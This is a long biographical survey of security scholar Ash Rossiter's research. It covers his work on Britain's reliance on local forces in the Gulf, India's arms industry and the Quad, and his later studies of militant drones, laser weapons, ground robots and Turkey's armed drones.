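# Ash Rossiter: academic career and research, from Gulf history to military robotics

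## Education and the history of Britain's local forces in the Gulf

Ash Rossiter is a security scholar who writes on military technology, arms industries and the history of the Gulf. He is an associate professor and lead researcher in defence and security at Rabdan Academy in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Rossiter took an MA in War Studies at King's College London in 2005 and a PhD at the University of Exeter in 2014, according to Rabdan Academy's profile, *Dr. Ashley Andrew Rossiter*. His author page on the website The Conversation says his doctorate came from Exeter's Institute for Arab and Islamic Studies. Before becoming an academic, he worked across the Middle East in government and the private sector, according to *Dr. Ash Rossiter*, a profile by Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, which he joined in 2015. His official biographies don't give his employers or posts from that period,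 or his nationality.

In his doctoral research, Rossiter examined how Britain kept order in the Gulf until 1971 with so few of its own soldiers there.

### The Gulf under British protection

Britain came to dominate the Arab shaikhdoms of the Gulf through a series of naval truces, without ever annexing them. In *Security in the Gulf*, Rossiter traces these truces to a quarrel over shipping. In the early 1800s the Qawasim, an Arab maritime power with ports on both shores of the lower Gulf, raided ships trading with British India and forced tolls on them. The English East India Company, which then governed much of India, sent eleven ships in 1809 to besiege and burn the Qasimi capital at Ras al-Khaimah. The raids resumed, and a second expedition captured the town in the winter of 1819–20.

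British officials then offered the coastal rulers the General Treaty of 1820, under which the rulers gave up piracy and flew a registered flag while British naval power guaranteed the peace. A broader Maritime Truce followed in 1835. The rulers liked it because the Indian Navy patrolled the pearl banks every diving season, and they renewed it each year until 1843, when they agreed to a ten-year truce. The Perpetual Maritime Truce followed in 1853. Five to seven warships were usually enough to enforce the system.

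British officials, who had called this shore the pirate coast, now called it the Trucial coast, and its shaikhdoms became the Trucial States. Smith (2024), in *An Empire of Influence?*, lists Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Ras al-Khaimah and Umm al-Quwain, with Fujairah becoming the seventh in 1952, when Britain recognised it as a separate shaikhdom. In 1892 the rulers had also promised Britain not to negotiate with any other power. Britain took charge of their foreign relations and gave them the status of "protected states", as it did with Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. The Sultanate of Muscat and Oman had a treaty of friendship with Britain from 1798 but never formally joined the truce.

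Historians call this kind of arrangement informal empire, meaning control of a territory through treaties and local rulers instead of annexation and direct rule. The historians Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher summed up the British preference as "informal control if possible, formal control if necessary". Rossiter adds a point from the literature on collaboration between empires and local elites that is important to his own argument. An empire relied more on local people where it committed fewer resources and had a looser legal hold.

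In 1820 Britain left a garrison of sepoys, Indian soldiers in British service, on Qishm Island off the Persian coast. Disease quickly weakened the garrison. Some of its troops then landed in Oman to confront the Bani Bu Ali tribe, but the tribe routed them. British officials concluded that they should never again station troops in the Gulf, and for about a century ships made troops largely unnecessary.

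### From warships to local soldiers

Rossiter's thesis, *Britain and the development of professional security forces in the Gulf* (2014), covers Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the Trucial States and Oman from 1921 to 1971. It starts from the point when ships alone were no longer enough for Britain in the region. Cambridge University Press published the book that grew from it, *Security in the Gulf*, in 2020. The book's preface repeats the thesis abstract almost word for word, so the central argument evidently did not change.

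The book is about local forces, meaning the police, gendarmeries and militaries that the Gulf states raised, often with British officers. In the book's *Conclusion* (2020), Rossiter defines them as salaried, uniformed and under central control. This distinguishes them from the armed retainers and tribal fighters the shaikhs had long relied on.

The first of these forces date from the years after the First World War. Britain had no troops in the area that could stop a plot against a ruler or a raid from the desert, apart from small sepoy detachments in Muscat and in Manama, the chief town of Bahrain. In the chapter *British India and Local Security Arrangements* (2020), Rossiter writes that hostile inhabitants, the summer climate and malaria in winter deterred Britain from sending more. The British Government of India therefore pressed the rulers to arm themselves. In Muscat it wanted the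 sultan to hold the land approaches to his capital. Kuwait faced raids by the Ikhwan, religiously inspired tribal fighters from central Arabia. In Bahrain, Britain supported the founding of the Bahrain Levy Corps in 1924 to protect the regent from his relatives.

Officials watched the cost of even this small corps closely. A correspondent in the India Office file *File 19/172 I (C 23) Bahrain Levy Corps* estimated that a captain would cost the Bahrain state about 1,500 rupees a month and a subaltern (a more junior officer) about 1,150. The officer appointed would also have to act as commandant of the state police. The file also covers the corps's disbandment.

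British interests moved inland in the 1930s, when Britain set up landing sites in the Gulf for its air route to Asia and oil companies began to explore and drill. Warships could punish a port but were of little use against unrest around an airfield or an oil camp. According to Rossiter's chapter *Local Militaries and Intensified British Interests* (2020), the Second World War made this limitation plain, and Britain responded by pressing the rulers harder to build up their own forces. After Indian independence in 1947, Britain gave up its hands-off approach to the shaikhdoms' internal affairs just as its ability to send forces abroad was shrinking. It had also lost the Indian Army, which had served the empire as a "fire brigade" from China to Africa.

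Britain relied on local forces in the Gulf rather than sending its own troops partly because they cost less. Rossiter also gives three political reasons that apply to outside powers in general. Intervention tends to damage the legitimacy of the leaders it is supposed to rescue, because they appear to govern by foreign permission. Foreign soldiers can provoke the population, and a deployment abroad can cause controversy at home. Local police paid by the ruler avoid most of these problems, which is why Rossiter places the Gulf in a long line of cases, going back to Rome and the Aztecs, of empires seeking "security on the cheap". He also notes the old objection that employers could never be sure of local recruits' loyalty. After the Indian revolt of 1857, Britain kept enough of its own troops in India to put down any future rising by its Indian soldiers.

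This is the basis for Rossiter's main claim, that between 1921 and 1971 Britain pushed the Gulf states to take on a growing share of the security burden. It wanted each ruler to hold a monopoly of force inside his territory and to be able to defend it against raiders and covetous neighbours. He argues in the preface that earlier studies largely missed this because they looked almost exclusively at Britain's formal military architecture. His evidence comes from India Office records and British government archives, some of them only recently declassified. Such records are very good evidence of what British officials wanted and would pay for, but weaker evidence of what the shaikhs wanted, because the shaikhs appear in them mostly as British officials described them.

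### The Trucial Oman Levies

Britain raised the Trucial Oman Levies, later the Trucial Oman Scouts, as the first military force in the Trucial States. Yates and Lord (2019), in *The Military and Police Forces of the Gulf States Volume 1*, date the force to 1951 and the first police force there to 1956. Rossiter discusses the formation of the Levies together with the slave trade in the interior and the role of John Bagot Glubb, the British officer who commanded Jordan's Arab Legion.

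Within two years British officials wanted the Levies to be larger. Saudi Arabia disputed the inland frontier, above all at the Buraimi oasis, where the lands of Abu Dhabi and Oman met. A 1953 Foreign Office file, *Recruitment and organisation of the Trucial Oman Levies*, contains the correspondence about the expansion. The Governor of Aden, the British territory in the far south-west of Arabia, agreed to lend 400 men temporarily from the Aden Protectorate Levies and set terms for the loan. Officials discussed how many men the Trucial force needed and whether the Aden soldiers should have a higher allowance while they served with it. They also had to prepare supplementary estimates for 1952–53 because the Gulf security force was running over its budget. In October 1955 the Levies drove a Saudi police detachment out of Buraimi.

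This episode complicates the general argument. The 400 reinforcements came from the other end of the Arabian Peninsula, so they were local only in that they were not British. More importantly, the Levies answered to British officials, not to any of the seven rulers. Britain may have wanted every shaikh to have a monopoly of force at home, but Britain itself controlled the most capable force on the Trucial coast.

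In the 1960s the richer rulers began to form their own armies. As Rossiter explains in the chapter *Local Forces and Britain's Silver Age in the Gulf* (2020), British officials saw no security gain for Britain in new militaries in the Trucial States or Bahrain. But they accepted that they could no longer prevent them, or stop them from growing too fast, so they tried to steer them by selling them British weapons and placing British officers in command, either on loan from the British forces or on private contracts. Yates and Lord count three shaikhdoms that had formed militaries by 1971, in addition to a fourth force on the same coast that Britain still controlled. This is an odd result for a policy meant to save money, and it makes "building up local forces" look in this case more like an attempt to limit damage than a deliberate plan.

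### Kuwait and the problem of protection

In Kuwait the policy came much closer to its textbook form. Kuwait became independent in June 1961 but still relied on Britain for protection against Iraq. Rossiter had covered this case before the book came out, in an article for the journal *Diplomacy and Statecraft*. *Screening the food from the flies* (Rossiter, 2017) follows successive British governments through the 1960s as the gap widened between their forces and their promises. They struggled to keep available even the minimum force they thought would forestall an Iraqi attack. Political conditions in Kuwait ruled out stationing troops there, so help would have to come from elsewhere, and the Iraqi threat kept changing.

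British officials therefore came to see the Kuwaiti military first as a way to cover the shortfall and later as a replacement for British protection. When civil servants in London questioned the money spent on local forces, supporters replied that it would save more in the long run by making British intervention less likely. This argument gained weight after 1966, when Britain cut its commitment to Kuwait to air support only, as Rossiter notes in the book. The policy was a sensible saving for Britain, but according to the 2017 article, self-reliance failed as a long-term strategy for Kuwait, which Iraq overran in 1990.

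The article thus separates the question of whether local forces saved the protector money from whether they kept the protected state safe, which the phrase "security on the cheap" can conflate. A companion piece in *Middle Eastern Studies*, *Survival of the Kuwaiti statelet* (2020), examines protection from the weaker party's side. It covers the 1920s, when Ikhwan raiders at one point threatened to conquer Kuwait and Ibn Saud, the future founder of Saudi Arabia, claimed large parts of its territory. Kuwait's Al Sabah rulers had to preserve their autonomy without knowing whether Britain would come to their aid. This focus partly answers the objection that a history written from British files shows the shaikhs only from outside. According to the author note in *Security in the Gulf*, Rossiter had also published in the *Journal of Imperial and Commonwealth History*. He later wrote about the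 Trucial States again in articles with Athol Yates.

### How far the argument reaches

Rossiter does not offer a general theory of why Britain built local forces. In his conclusion he concedes that a study of fifty years and several states will always contain anomalies, and that how far Britain was involved in founding and running these forces varied considerably. His cases support this, since a levy corps to guard a regent from his family has little in common with an army meant to hold off Iraq.

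He also accepts that the policy often failed to meet its own aims. Local forces were supposed to spare Britain from intervening, yet after the Second World War Britain became more and more involved in the internal security of several of the states it protected. Because of that involvement, Simon C. Smith, a historian at the University of Hull, finds it debatable whether "informal empire", a term in the thesis's subtitle, still fits the relationship. Smith points out that Britain's treaty rights covered little beyond foreign relations, but that oil and trade made it far more willing to interfere after 1945. In 1953 the Foreign Office told its new Political Resident, the senior British official in the Gulf, to exert enough influence to keep the rulers' policies from conflicting with Britain's. The term fits the 1950s well enough if it means control without annexation, of which British officers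 in a shaikh's police are a good example, but Rossiter's own evidence counts against it if it implies leaving internal affairs alone.

Historians disagree more sharply about what happened after British forces left in 1971. In the chapter *Securing the Gulf after Britain's Withdrawal* (2020), Rossiter writes that British planners expected their future influence to rest on the rulers' continued need for Britons in senior security posts. He argues that because these posts had never depended on treaties or bases, the influence that came with them survived the withdrawal and continues to the present day. Smith quotes Rossiter's remark that British engagement in security "was not a tap that could be turned off" and groups him with historians who, in Smith's view, overstate how much British influence survived.

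Smith's counter-evidence is mostly about arms sales. In June 1972 Shaikh Zaid of Abu Dhabi told the British ambassador that he would buy French Mirage fighters and Puma helicopters because Britain could supply nothing comparable. By 1978 a British official was describing France as "dominant" in arms supply to Abu Dhabi. In *Imperialism after empire?*, Smith (2022) found much the same in Qatar, where the British ambassador reported at the end of 1980 that France had a near monopoly of defence sales.

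None of this directly contradicts Rossiter's claim about personnel, because a ruler can keep a British adviser and still buy French jets. Smith's Qatari material also gives Rossiter some support. In 1978 the British ambassador described a community of British professionals "guiding and advising" Qataris in almost every field. When war broke out between Iran and Iraq in 1980, Qatar's heir apparent asked Britain to survey all of Qatar's armed services, and a British major general agreed to lead the work. But British officials in the 1960s had wanted the new Gulf armies to have British weapons as well as British commanders, and within a decade of withdrawal the weapons aim had largely failed in Abu Dhabi and Qatar.

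## Khalifa University from 2015: teaching, colleagues and joint research

A year after finishing his doctorate, Rossiter joined Khalifa University's Institute of International and Civil Security as assistant professor of international security. The university had recently founded the institute to house a new master's degree, according to Zawya's *Announcement heralds the launch of the region's first graduate program* (2011). "Civil security" in the degree's title covers disasters and emergencies as well as crime and terrorism. The National's *New civil security programme a first in UAE* linked the launch to concern among academics and professionals that the country was ill-prepared for disasters, and reported 17 students in the first intake. The students attend part-time, and Khalifa University describes them as working professionals from the police, the military and government ministries.

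Khalifa University lists five courses under Rossiter's name: International Security, Emerging Technology and Security, Intelligence and National Security, Changing Character of Warfare, and Research Methods in the Social Sciences. He also wrote policy reports and evaluations for several governments, which the university does not name.

Colleagues at the institute modelled disruptions to the UAE's food and water supply and studied its climate commitments. Rossiter's project, as Khalifa University describes it, tested whether existing models of innovation cycles fit military technology. Engineers run into unforeseen obstacles, and armed forces may see no use for a system even when it works. He also joined a project that traced how governments changed their policies towards foreign conflicts. The researchers compared the output of state-owned news agencies from 2012 to 2016, using software that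 scores how similar texts are. One of his partners on the project was Brendon J. Cannon, who became his most frequent co-author.

### Brendon Cannon and India's arms industry

Cannon is a political scientist who earned his doctorate at the University of Utah in 2009 and joined Khalifa in 2016, according to Khalifa University's *Dr. Brendon Cannon*. He was already interested in the Horn of Africa and the western Indian Ocean when he began working with Rossiter, and his courses on intelligence, technology and the changing nature of war closely matched Rossiter's. In 2017 the two began a project on the Indo-Pacific, strategists' name for the Indian and Pacific oceans when treated as one region. They wanted to know whether established and rising powers would fight over the region's future, and how small and medium powers would cope if they did. Routledge published their co-edited volume, *Conflict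 and Cooperation in the Indo-Pacific*, in 2020.

Before that, Rossiter and Cannon (2019) asked in *Making arms in India* whether India could stop relying on foreign suppliers for its weapons. Most specialists think very few states can. Leading-edge weapons keep getting more expensive, and production now stretches across many countries, so a state that insists on making everything itself pays heavily. India, a leading arms importer, was nevertheless trying again under Make in India, a wider industrial programme, and also hoped to become a significant exporter.

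Rossiter and Cannon used a strict definition, counting a weapon as made in India only if Indians largely develop, design and manufacture it there. They compared the new strategy with India's earlier campaigns for self-reliance, which had produced little, and drew on Indian government reports and international arms-trade data. They concluded that India would almost certainly not achieve self-reliance, for systemic, structural and technological reasons.

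India's defence research organisation had more than 50 laboratories, over 5,000 scientists and about 25,000 other staff, so the problem was not a lack of state effort. Money is a more likely part of the explanation, since India was spending about $66.5 billion a year on defence and China $250 billion. The forecast also depends heavily on the definition, as one of the article's examples shows. In 2015 India exported avionics for Malaysia's Su-30 fighters, which are similar to India's own. The Su-30 is a Russian design, so the sale earned India money without making it more self-reliant. An Indian government might be satisfied with rising exports, but they would not prove Rossiter and Cannon wrong.

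### Why the Quad stays informal

In *Locating the Quad*, Cannon and Rossiter (2022) examined the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, or Quad, which brings together Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Some observers see it as the beginnings of an Asian NATO, others as an empty gesture. Cannon and Rossiter asked what the four governments want from it and why, if they have a serious purpose, they keep it so loosely organized.

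Scholars call groups like the G20 informal intergovernmental organisations. Their member governments meet regularly, but the groups have no founding treaty and usually no permanent secretariat. Research on them has mostly left security aside, because theorists tend to assume that states facing a common threat will form an alliance. In *Localizando al Quad*, the Spanish version of their article, Cannon and Rossiter (2023) reply that NATO is a poor guide to how states usually behave. Following the political scientist Barry Posen, they note that states have rarely built joint commands and bureaucracies until well into a war, if at all. Their own example of a looser tie is the Entente Cordiale of 1904 between Britain and France. An opponent can see from such an arrangement that an alliance could follow if fighting started.

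Because the Quad is informal, its members keep their freedom of action and do not have to take orders from Washington. They can also show China that they are drawing together without spelling out what they would do in a crisis. But a treaty would make deterrence more credible, because its promises are specific and legally binding, and a vague group invites suspicion about its real intentions. Cannon and Rossiter think informality is still worthwhile for these four governments, at least for now, because their positions on China differ.

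Much of Cannon and Rossiter's evidence is historical. The Quad first met in May 2007, at the prompting of the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe, but they trace it further back. The four countries had coordinated relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Australia, Japan and the United States had also held a three-way security dialogue since 2002, on top of defence treaties from the early Cold War. The Quad is therefore largely an older three-way partnership with India added. India was slow to join in, partly because it had long practised non-alignment and had preferred Moscow to the West when it did choose partners. They cite their own article on Indian arms for the last point.

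They find that the Quad has a purpose, to meet the long-term challenge from China, and that its informality is geopolitically necessary. They decline to judge whether the approach is wise.

But a group with no serious purpose might look much the same. When Rossiter and Cannon wrote, the Quad had no budget or signed agreements, and it advertised uncontroversial work such as a plan for India to make American vaccines with American and Japanese money and Australian logistics. Better evidence comes from outside the Quad's meetings. In *Quad in the Indo-Pacific*, a policy brief restating the argument, they point out that the four countries have steadily strengthened their defence ties in pairs and threes as well as together. This supports the claim about China, but the ties might have grown without the Quad, so it is unclear how much the Quad adds to them.

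### Japan's navy and Central Asia

Two further articles are about Japan. One, published in *Asian Security* in 2022 and listed on the Balsillie School's page *Brendon J. Cannon*, concerns the symbolic value of Japan's aircraft carriers. Rossiter and Cannon wrote the other with Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo. *Looking under the hood of joint naval exercises* (2025) uses Japan's exercises in the Indo-Pacific to examine what states believe they gain from training at sea together.

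*Geopolitical conceptualizations of Central Asia*, a conference paper (Rossiter 2022), considers whether all this attention to the sea is a mistake. In the early twentieth century, the geographer Halford Mackinder argued that a great power on the edge of the Eurasian "heartland" would dominate world politics if it gained control of that interior. Some writers now see China's growing influence in Central Asia as fulfilling this prediction. Rossiter argued that Chinese dominance there was neither straightforward nor likely to be complete, and that much Chinese activity in the region did not come from central government policy. He still criticised American strategy for neglecting the region, because he regards China as primarily a continental power.

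Rossiter and Cannon returned to the subject in July 2025 with *Rethinking and arresting Eurasian hegemony*, an article in *International Affairs*. According to the summary on Presseplus' subscription page for the journal, *International Affairs Abo*, control of Central Asia would give China vital resources, better connections and even maritime options. This is a stronger statement of the danger than the conference paper gave. The two positions are compatible, since the paper concerns how likely Chinese control is and the summary describes what it would bring. But the case for diverting American effort to Central Asia depends on both, and the doubts raised in 2022 about the likelihood of Chinese control weaken it.

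### British intelligence and imported soldiers, with Athol Yates

While working on the Indo-Pacific, Rossiter continued his research on the Gulf with another colleague at the institute, Athol Yates, who taught security, disaster management and public policy. Yates's extensive writing on the Emirati military includes *Western Military Expatriates in the Armed Forces of the UAE*, a history of its foreign officers. The two later also wrote about present-day Emirati defence policy, but their historical articles are closely related to the subject of Rossiter's thesis.

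*Britain and the Protection of the Gulf During the Second World War* (Rossiter and Yates, 2023) is the first account of how Britain defended the region in those years. Germany, Italy and Japan each tested British defences there at some point. Britain had other priorities, so officials in the Gulf received few resources and mostly improvised. The article provides the wartime background to *Security in the Gulf*.

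An earlier article is about how Britain found out what was going on in the Trucial States, where it had no colonial administration to send it reports. In January 1956 about 30 men of the Trucial force walked out of their post in Sharjah, apparently over the arrest of a comrade, and their commander discharged them. The British learned only some time later that Saudi radio propaganda had made the men afraid for their families in Liwa, in the south of Abu Dhabi.

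Yates and Rossiter (2020), in *Intelligence collection in Arabia*, reconstruct Britain's approach from declassified files and from interviews and letters with retired officers. From 1956 to 1971 Britain relied on a small group of roaming officers who gathered information on everything from tribal politics to the position of an oil company's survey camp. Some belonged to the Trucial Oman Scouts. Others, known as desert intelligence officers, were British Army officers who reported directly to Britain's political representatives. One of them, Captain Gowlett, wore Arab robes and a curved dagger on patrol and carried an old rifle like those of the local men. Another, working across the border in Oman, rented a mud house for his team in the town of Sumail but slept in a barracks 17 kilometres away for safety.

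The article is also relevant to the argument about how much British influence outlasted the withdrawal of 1971. Of the last three intelligence officers in the UAE, two went home and one took a contract with the small military of Ras al-Khaimah's ruler. That fits Rossiter's view that British personnel stayed on because rulers wanted them, though one officer is weak evidence.

Retired officers have some reason to remember their work as effective, and the pair's next article on the subject, *Mitigating the Risks of Imported Soldiery*, is much less flattering. Yates and Rossiter (2025) study recruits from Dhofar, the restive southern province of Oman, who served in the Trucial States and then the UAE from the late 1950s to 1973. Rulers have often hired foreign soldiers to save money or to avoid arming subjects they did not trust. These soldiers can bring subversive ideas or conflicts from home,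 and scholars have paid little attention to how employers try to reduce that risk.

Intelligence was one of the weak precautions Britain took with the Dhofaris. Yates and Rossiter conclude that British officers could not penetrate the Dhofaris' language and society, and that they misjudged in their threat assessments how the conflict in Dhofar would affect the men. An officer who could chat with a shaikh in Abu Dhabi might therefore know very little about the soldiers in his own camp. Like the men Britain borrowed from Aden, the Dhofaris were "local forces" only in a loose sense.

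This last article runs from page 269 to page 290 of *Armed Forces & Society*. The Rabdan Academy profile wrongly lists it with the same page numbers as the study of Japan's exercises.

### Three books in 2020

Rossiter published three books in 2020: *Security in the Gulf*, which drew on his doctoral work, and two collections of chapters by many contributors, one on the Indo-Pacific with Cannon and one on military robotics. Khalifa University (2021) called this a rare feat. In the same announcement, which was the university's own publicity, Rossiter credited "the research and publication culture fostered by the KU leadership" and the encouragement he had received in his college. He gave articles in leading journals priority over books, and had published more than a dozen articles and chapters alongside the three volumes.

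He had two more books under contract by then. Lynne Rienner published *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, which he wrote with Peter Layton, in 2024. The other, an intelligence history with Yates for Georgetown University Press, does not seem to have appeared. Rossiter's profile at Rabdan Academy, which includes articles from 2025, lists four books, none from Georgetown.

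## The turn to drones, lasers and ground robots, 2018 to 2023

Rossiter published his first articles on military technology in 2018, a year after his study of Kuwait. One was about militant groups that fly drones and the other about laser weapons. Over the next five years he also wrote about ground robots, Turkish drones and artificial intelligence (AI), while continuing to publish on Gulf history.

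Rossiter's publications show that he turned to military technology, but not why. The author note to *Participation in Warfare* (Rossiter, 2019) adds the military to the sectors he had worked in before academia, but doesn't give his role. The article itself is more helpful because it connects Gulf history with military technology. In a second version, *Changing Participation in War* (Rossiter, 2021), he argues that governments increasingly use surrogates to fight for them, to spare their own soldiers and lower the political risk to their leaders. His examples of human surrogates include the local forces Britain relied on in eastern Arabia, for which he cites his own article on Kuwait. He then extends the idea to machines, writing that "the surrogate is increasingly a technological platform".

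In this account, an armed drone does for a government today roughly what a locally recruited levy did for Britain in the 1920s. The parallel is limited because Rossiter's list of local fighters' advantages includes their knowledge of the place and their legitimacy among its people, and a drone has neither. He had already written about drones and lasers by May 2019, when the first version came out, so he may have noticed the connection only after changing subject.

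### Militant groups and drones

*Drone usage by militant groups* (Rossiter, 2018) asked whether the threat from militants' drones deserved so much attention. American commanders were alarmed at the time. In May 2017 the head of US Special Operations Command, speaking about the fight for the Iraqi city of Mosul, called Islamic State's modified commercial drones the "most daunting problem" his troops had faced in 2016. Rossiter surveyed how various groups had used drones on the battlefield and for wider strategic purposes, and tried to explain why other groups had not used them.

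Rossiter found that the answer depended on the setting of the conflict, the group's aims and its capacity to adopt the technology. The last factor comes from adoption capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. He expected better drones to attract more groups, but also expected the groups' opponents to find countermeasures, as they had with earlier weapons. In 2021 he still thought militants used drones mainly for reconnaissance and propaganda.

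That was already out of date for at least one group, Yemen's Houthis. War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, counted 115 Houthi drone attacks between April 2018, when Rossiter's article came out, and October 2019. The Houthis were among the very few militant groups with military-grade drones, so their attacks support his point about capacity but weaken the case for calm. Drones have since spread to armed groups in almost every conflict region, according to the GNET research network. But Chávez and Swed, in *The empirical determinants of violent nonstate actor drone adoption*, still found wide variation in which groups used them.

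### Laser weapons and the price of enthusiasm

Rossiter's next article, *High-Energy Laser Weapons* (Rossiter, 2018), appeared in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* and examined lasers with a continuous output of at least 20 kilowatts. Armed forces had wanted laser weapons for half a century but had hardly ever managed to use them. Rossiter used the American record to argue for caution when many defence professionals believed these lasers were about to become standard equipment.

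In January 1962, less than two years after the first laser, one American general suggested in a letter to another that the laser might be the biggest advance in weapons since the atomic bomb. Lasers soon proved useful for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Building one that could destroy a missile was much harder, because the beam had to stay powerful and focused over a great distance. The US Air Force began the Airborne Laser project in the 1990s, hoping to destroy ballistic missiles from hundreds of kilometres away. The laser was so large that only a Boeing 747 could carry it, but its beam was weak, so the aircraft would have had to circle very close to the enemy's launch sites. The United States spent $5 billion on the project before cancelling it in 2012.

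Rossiter attributes this persistence mainly to the possibility that a laser able to stop ballistic missiles might upset the nuclear balance, which led American officials to treat its readiness as secondary. Fear of the Soviet Union added to the pressure. In the late 1980s the Pentagon repeatedly warned of a "laser gap", although the Soviet Union never got past an early prototype. American research spending on these lasers peaked in 1989 and fell quickly once it became clear that Soviet progress was slow. This is some of his best evidence, since it shows that spending followed the perceived threat more closely than laboratory results. He also suspects that defence contractors, who stood to win the research money, encouraged the enthusiasm.

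But Rossiter concedes that he cannot calculate how much difference hype made. Hype may even help a technology that takes decades to mature, by keeping it funded. He objects to expecting results too soon and neglecting other technologies in the meantime. He recommends that the Pentagon spread its research money over many emerging technologies and include commercial firms.

He was more hopeful about smaller lasers for shooting down rockets, mortar rounds and cheap drones at short range. Commercial demand had made fibre lasers more compact, and each shot would cost almost nothing. The US Army was working with a 10-kilowatt system and the Navy with a 30-kilowatt one. He expected more armed forces to field such weapons soon.

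Laser weapons have advanced since then, but more slowly than planned. Rossiter reported that Britain would test its DragonFire laser by 2019, but Jules Gaspard, writing in Military Strategy Magazine in 2025, dates the successful test to 2024. Gaspard also describes an Australian laser, Apollo, that can reportedly shoot down twenty drones a minute for less than ten cents a shot. The largest electrical laser now produces 300 kilowatts, according to Physics Today's *The new laser weapons*, ten times the output of the Navy system Rossiter described.

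### Ground robots and the idea of a revolution

In 2020 Rossiter edited a special issue of the journal *Small Wars & Insurgencies* on robotics and autonomous systems. Armed forces use this term for uncrewed machines of all kinds, from remotely controlled ones to those that act with little human direction. Routledge republished the issue as a book, *Robotics, Autonomous Systems and Contemporary International Security* (2021).

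Five of its nine chapters after the introduction are about drones. Marc DeVore examines how rivalry between American organisations shaped the country's rise as a drone power, and Cannon asks what Somalia's government gains from armed drone strikes on its territory. Other chapters cover how far soldiers can trust machines and what AI might do for Chinese private security companies. Peter Layton, who wrote the chapter on the Chinese companies, later co-wrote *Warfare in the Robotics Age* with Rossiter.

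Rossiter's introduction, *The impact of robotics and autonomous systems (RAS) across the conflict spectrum* (2020), discusses the long debate about revolutions in military affairs, which are changes in technology, organisation and doctrine large enough to alter how wars are fought. Rossiter notes that such a revolution can come from reorganising an army as well as from inventing a weapon. The book's description contrasts robotics with the atomic bomb, a single invention that transformed international security. In robotics, several technologies are maturing together, which makes it harder to say when a revolution has begun. Paul Lushenko judged in a 2021 review that the special issue reinforced and expanded three earlier "waves" of research on drone warfare.

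Rossiter's own chapter, *Bots on the ground*, examines whether uncrewed military ground vehicles would cause such a revolution. These vehicles differ in autonomy, meaning how much they can do without a human directing each step. A distant driver steers a teleoperated vehicle, while an autonomous vehicle's software uses sensor data to choose its course. Many designs combine the two.

Expectations of ground robots had risen after Russia announced that it had sent an armed one, the Uran-9, to Syria. Rossiter set them against a long history of disappointment. The Soviet Union had sent two battalions of remote-controlled "teletanks" against Finland in 1940, and the American armed forces had funded one battlefield robot after another in the 1980s. The successes were mostly in bomb disposal, beginning with a British machine called Wheelbarrow in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s. The Uran-9 was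 another disappointment. Its designers had intended it to have a control range of several kilometres, but in April 2018 a researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute reported that operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings.

Ground robots are harder to use than drones, partly because buildings and hills block their radio links. Drones could also use communications networks that armed forces had already built for aircraft. The robots that American troops took to Iraq broke down too often, and human drivers still coped better with snow, dust and low sun. Ground robots might not save manpower either, since a large one with weapons or complex sensors might need two or three operators.

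Rossiter concluded that ground robots would almost certainly become a major feature of land warfare, perhaps an indispensable one, but that people would keep expecting a revolution too soon. This is a sensible reading of the engineering, but it is hard to prove wrong, because slow adoption would fit his caution about timing and rapid adoption would fit his claim that the robots would matter.

### How Turkey became a drone power

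Rossiter studied Turkey, where armed drones had already changed what the country could do. He and Cannon define an armed drone as a reusable uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. By 2020 Turkey was one of the world's most prolific users of them and was becoming a major exporter. In *Turkey's rise as a drone power*, Rossiter and Cannon (2022) accept that the state made a concerted effort, but they put more weight on what Turkish leaders learned from using the drones, whereas most analysts credited long-term strategic calculation. Rossiter and Cannon describe the result as a "non-linear evolution", in which experience changed both military tactics and foreign policy.

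Rossiter had set out much of the evidence a few months earlier in an essay, *Turkey's Path to Drone Power* (Rossiter, 2021). Turkey stopped buying drones from Israel in the early 2000s for political reasons and could not get Predators from the United States, so its government funded drones made at home. Work on the Bayraktar TB2 began in 2009 at Baykar, a family firm whose chief engineer, Selçuk Bayraktar, is President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law. The TB2 can fly for 24 hours and has carried laser-guided munitions since 2015. A state-owned company built the larger Anka-S, which operators can control by satellite.

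Rossiter and Cannon had predicted that India would fail to become self-reliant in arms. Turkey's success is consistent with that prediction, because Turkey concentrated on one niche and still imported sensors and other sensitive parts. When Rossiter wrote the essay, the United States, Britain and Canada had signalled that they would stop selling Turkey such parts.

Turkish forces first used their armed drones against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a militant group they have fought for decades, and its allies in Syria. In a 2018 operation in northern Syria, Turkey and its local allies claimed to have killed 3,391 fighters. They credited drones with 449 of these deaths and with finding the targets for another 680. Turkish commanders had also seen that anti-tank missiles and roadside bombs threatened their armoured vehicles, and that shoulder-fired missiles threatened their low-flying aircraft.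 Drones let Turkey attack with fewer casualties of its own, which made further interventions more attractive to its leaders.

The TB2 faced a harder test in Libya. In June 2019 Turkey sent ten of the drones to help the government in Tripoli, which the Libyan National Army was attacking. Turkish personnel put up relay masts to extend the drones' range. According to some reports, the attackers had destroyed all ten by the end of October, using Chinese-made Wing Loong drones. Baykar could not build replacements fast enough, and by the end of the year the government appeared to be losing.

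Turkey then did much better in Syria. After an airstrike killed about three dozen Turkish soldiers in late February 2020, Turkey launched a five-day air campaign against the Syrian army. Its drones reportedly disabled eight Russian-made air-defence systems. Turkish officials boasted of a drone "swarm", but Rossiter considers this an exaggeration and credits Turkey's combined use of drones, rockets and artillery. In Libya that spring, drones and Turkish warships attacked the al-Watiya air base, government forces captured it, and the offensive against Tripoli collapsed.

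Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones in its autumn 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. The drones destroyed armoured vehicles and anti-aircraft systems, and gave Azerbaijani ground forces close air support. Azerbaijan also had Israeli attack drones and a detailed digital model of the mountains, bought from an Israeli contractor, so Turkish equipment was only part of the reason for its victory.

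Libya is the best evidence that Turkey learned from experience, because the same type of drone failed and then succeeded in the same war. But Turkey had also modified the TB2, in ways that Rossiter cannot specify, and brought in warships, so the recovery may owe as much to extra force as to better tactics. Long-term planning also explains more than the article's emphasis suggests. Experience shaped how Turkey used the drones, but it had them because Ankara had been paying for the TB2 for ten years before the losses in Libya.

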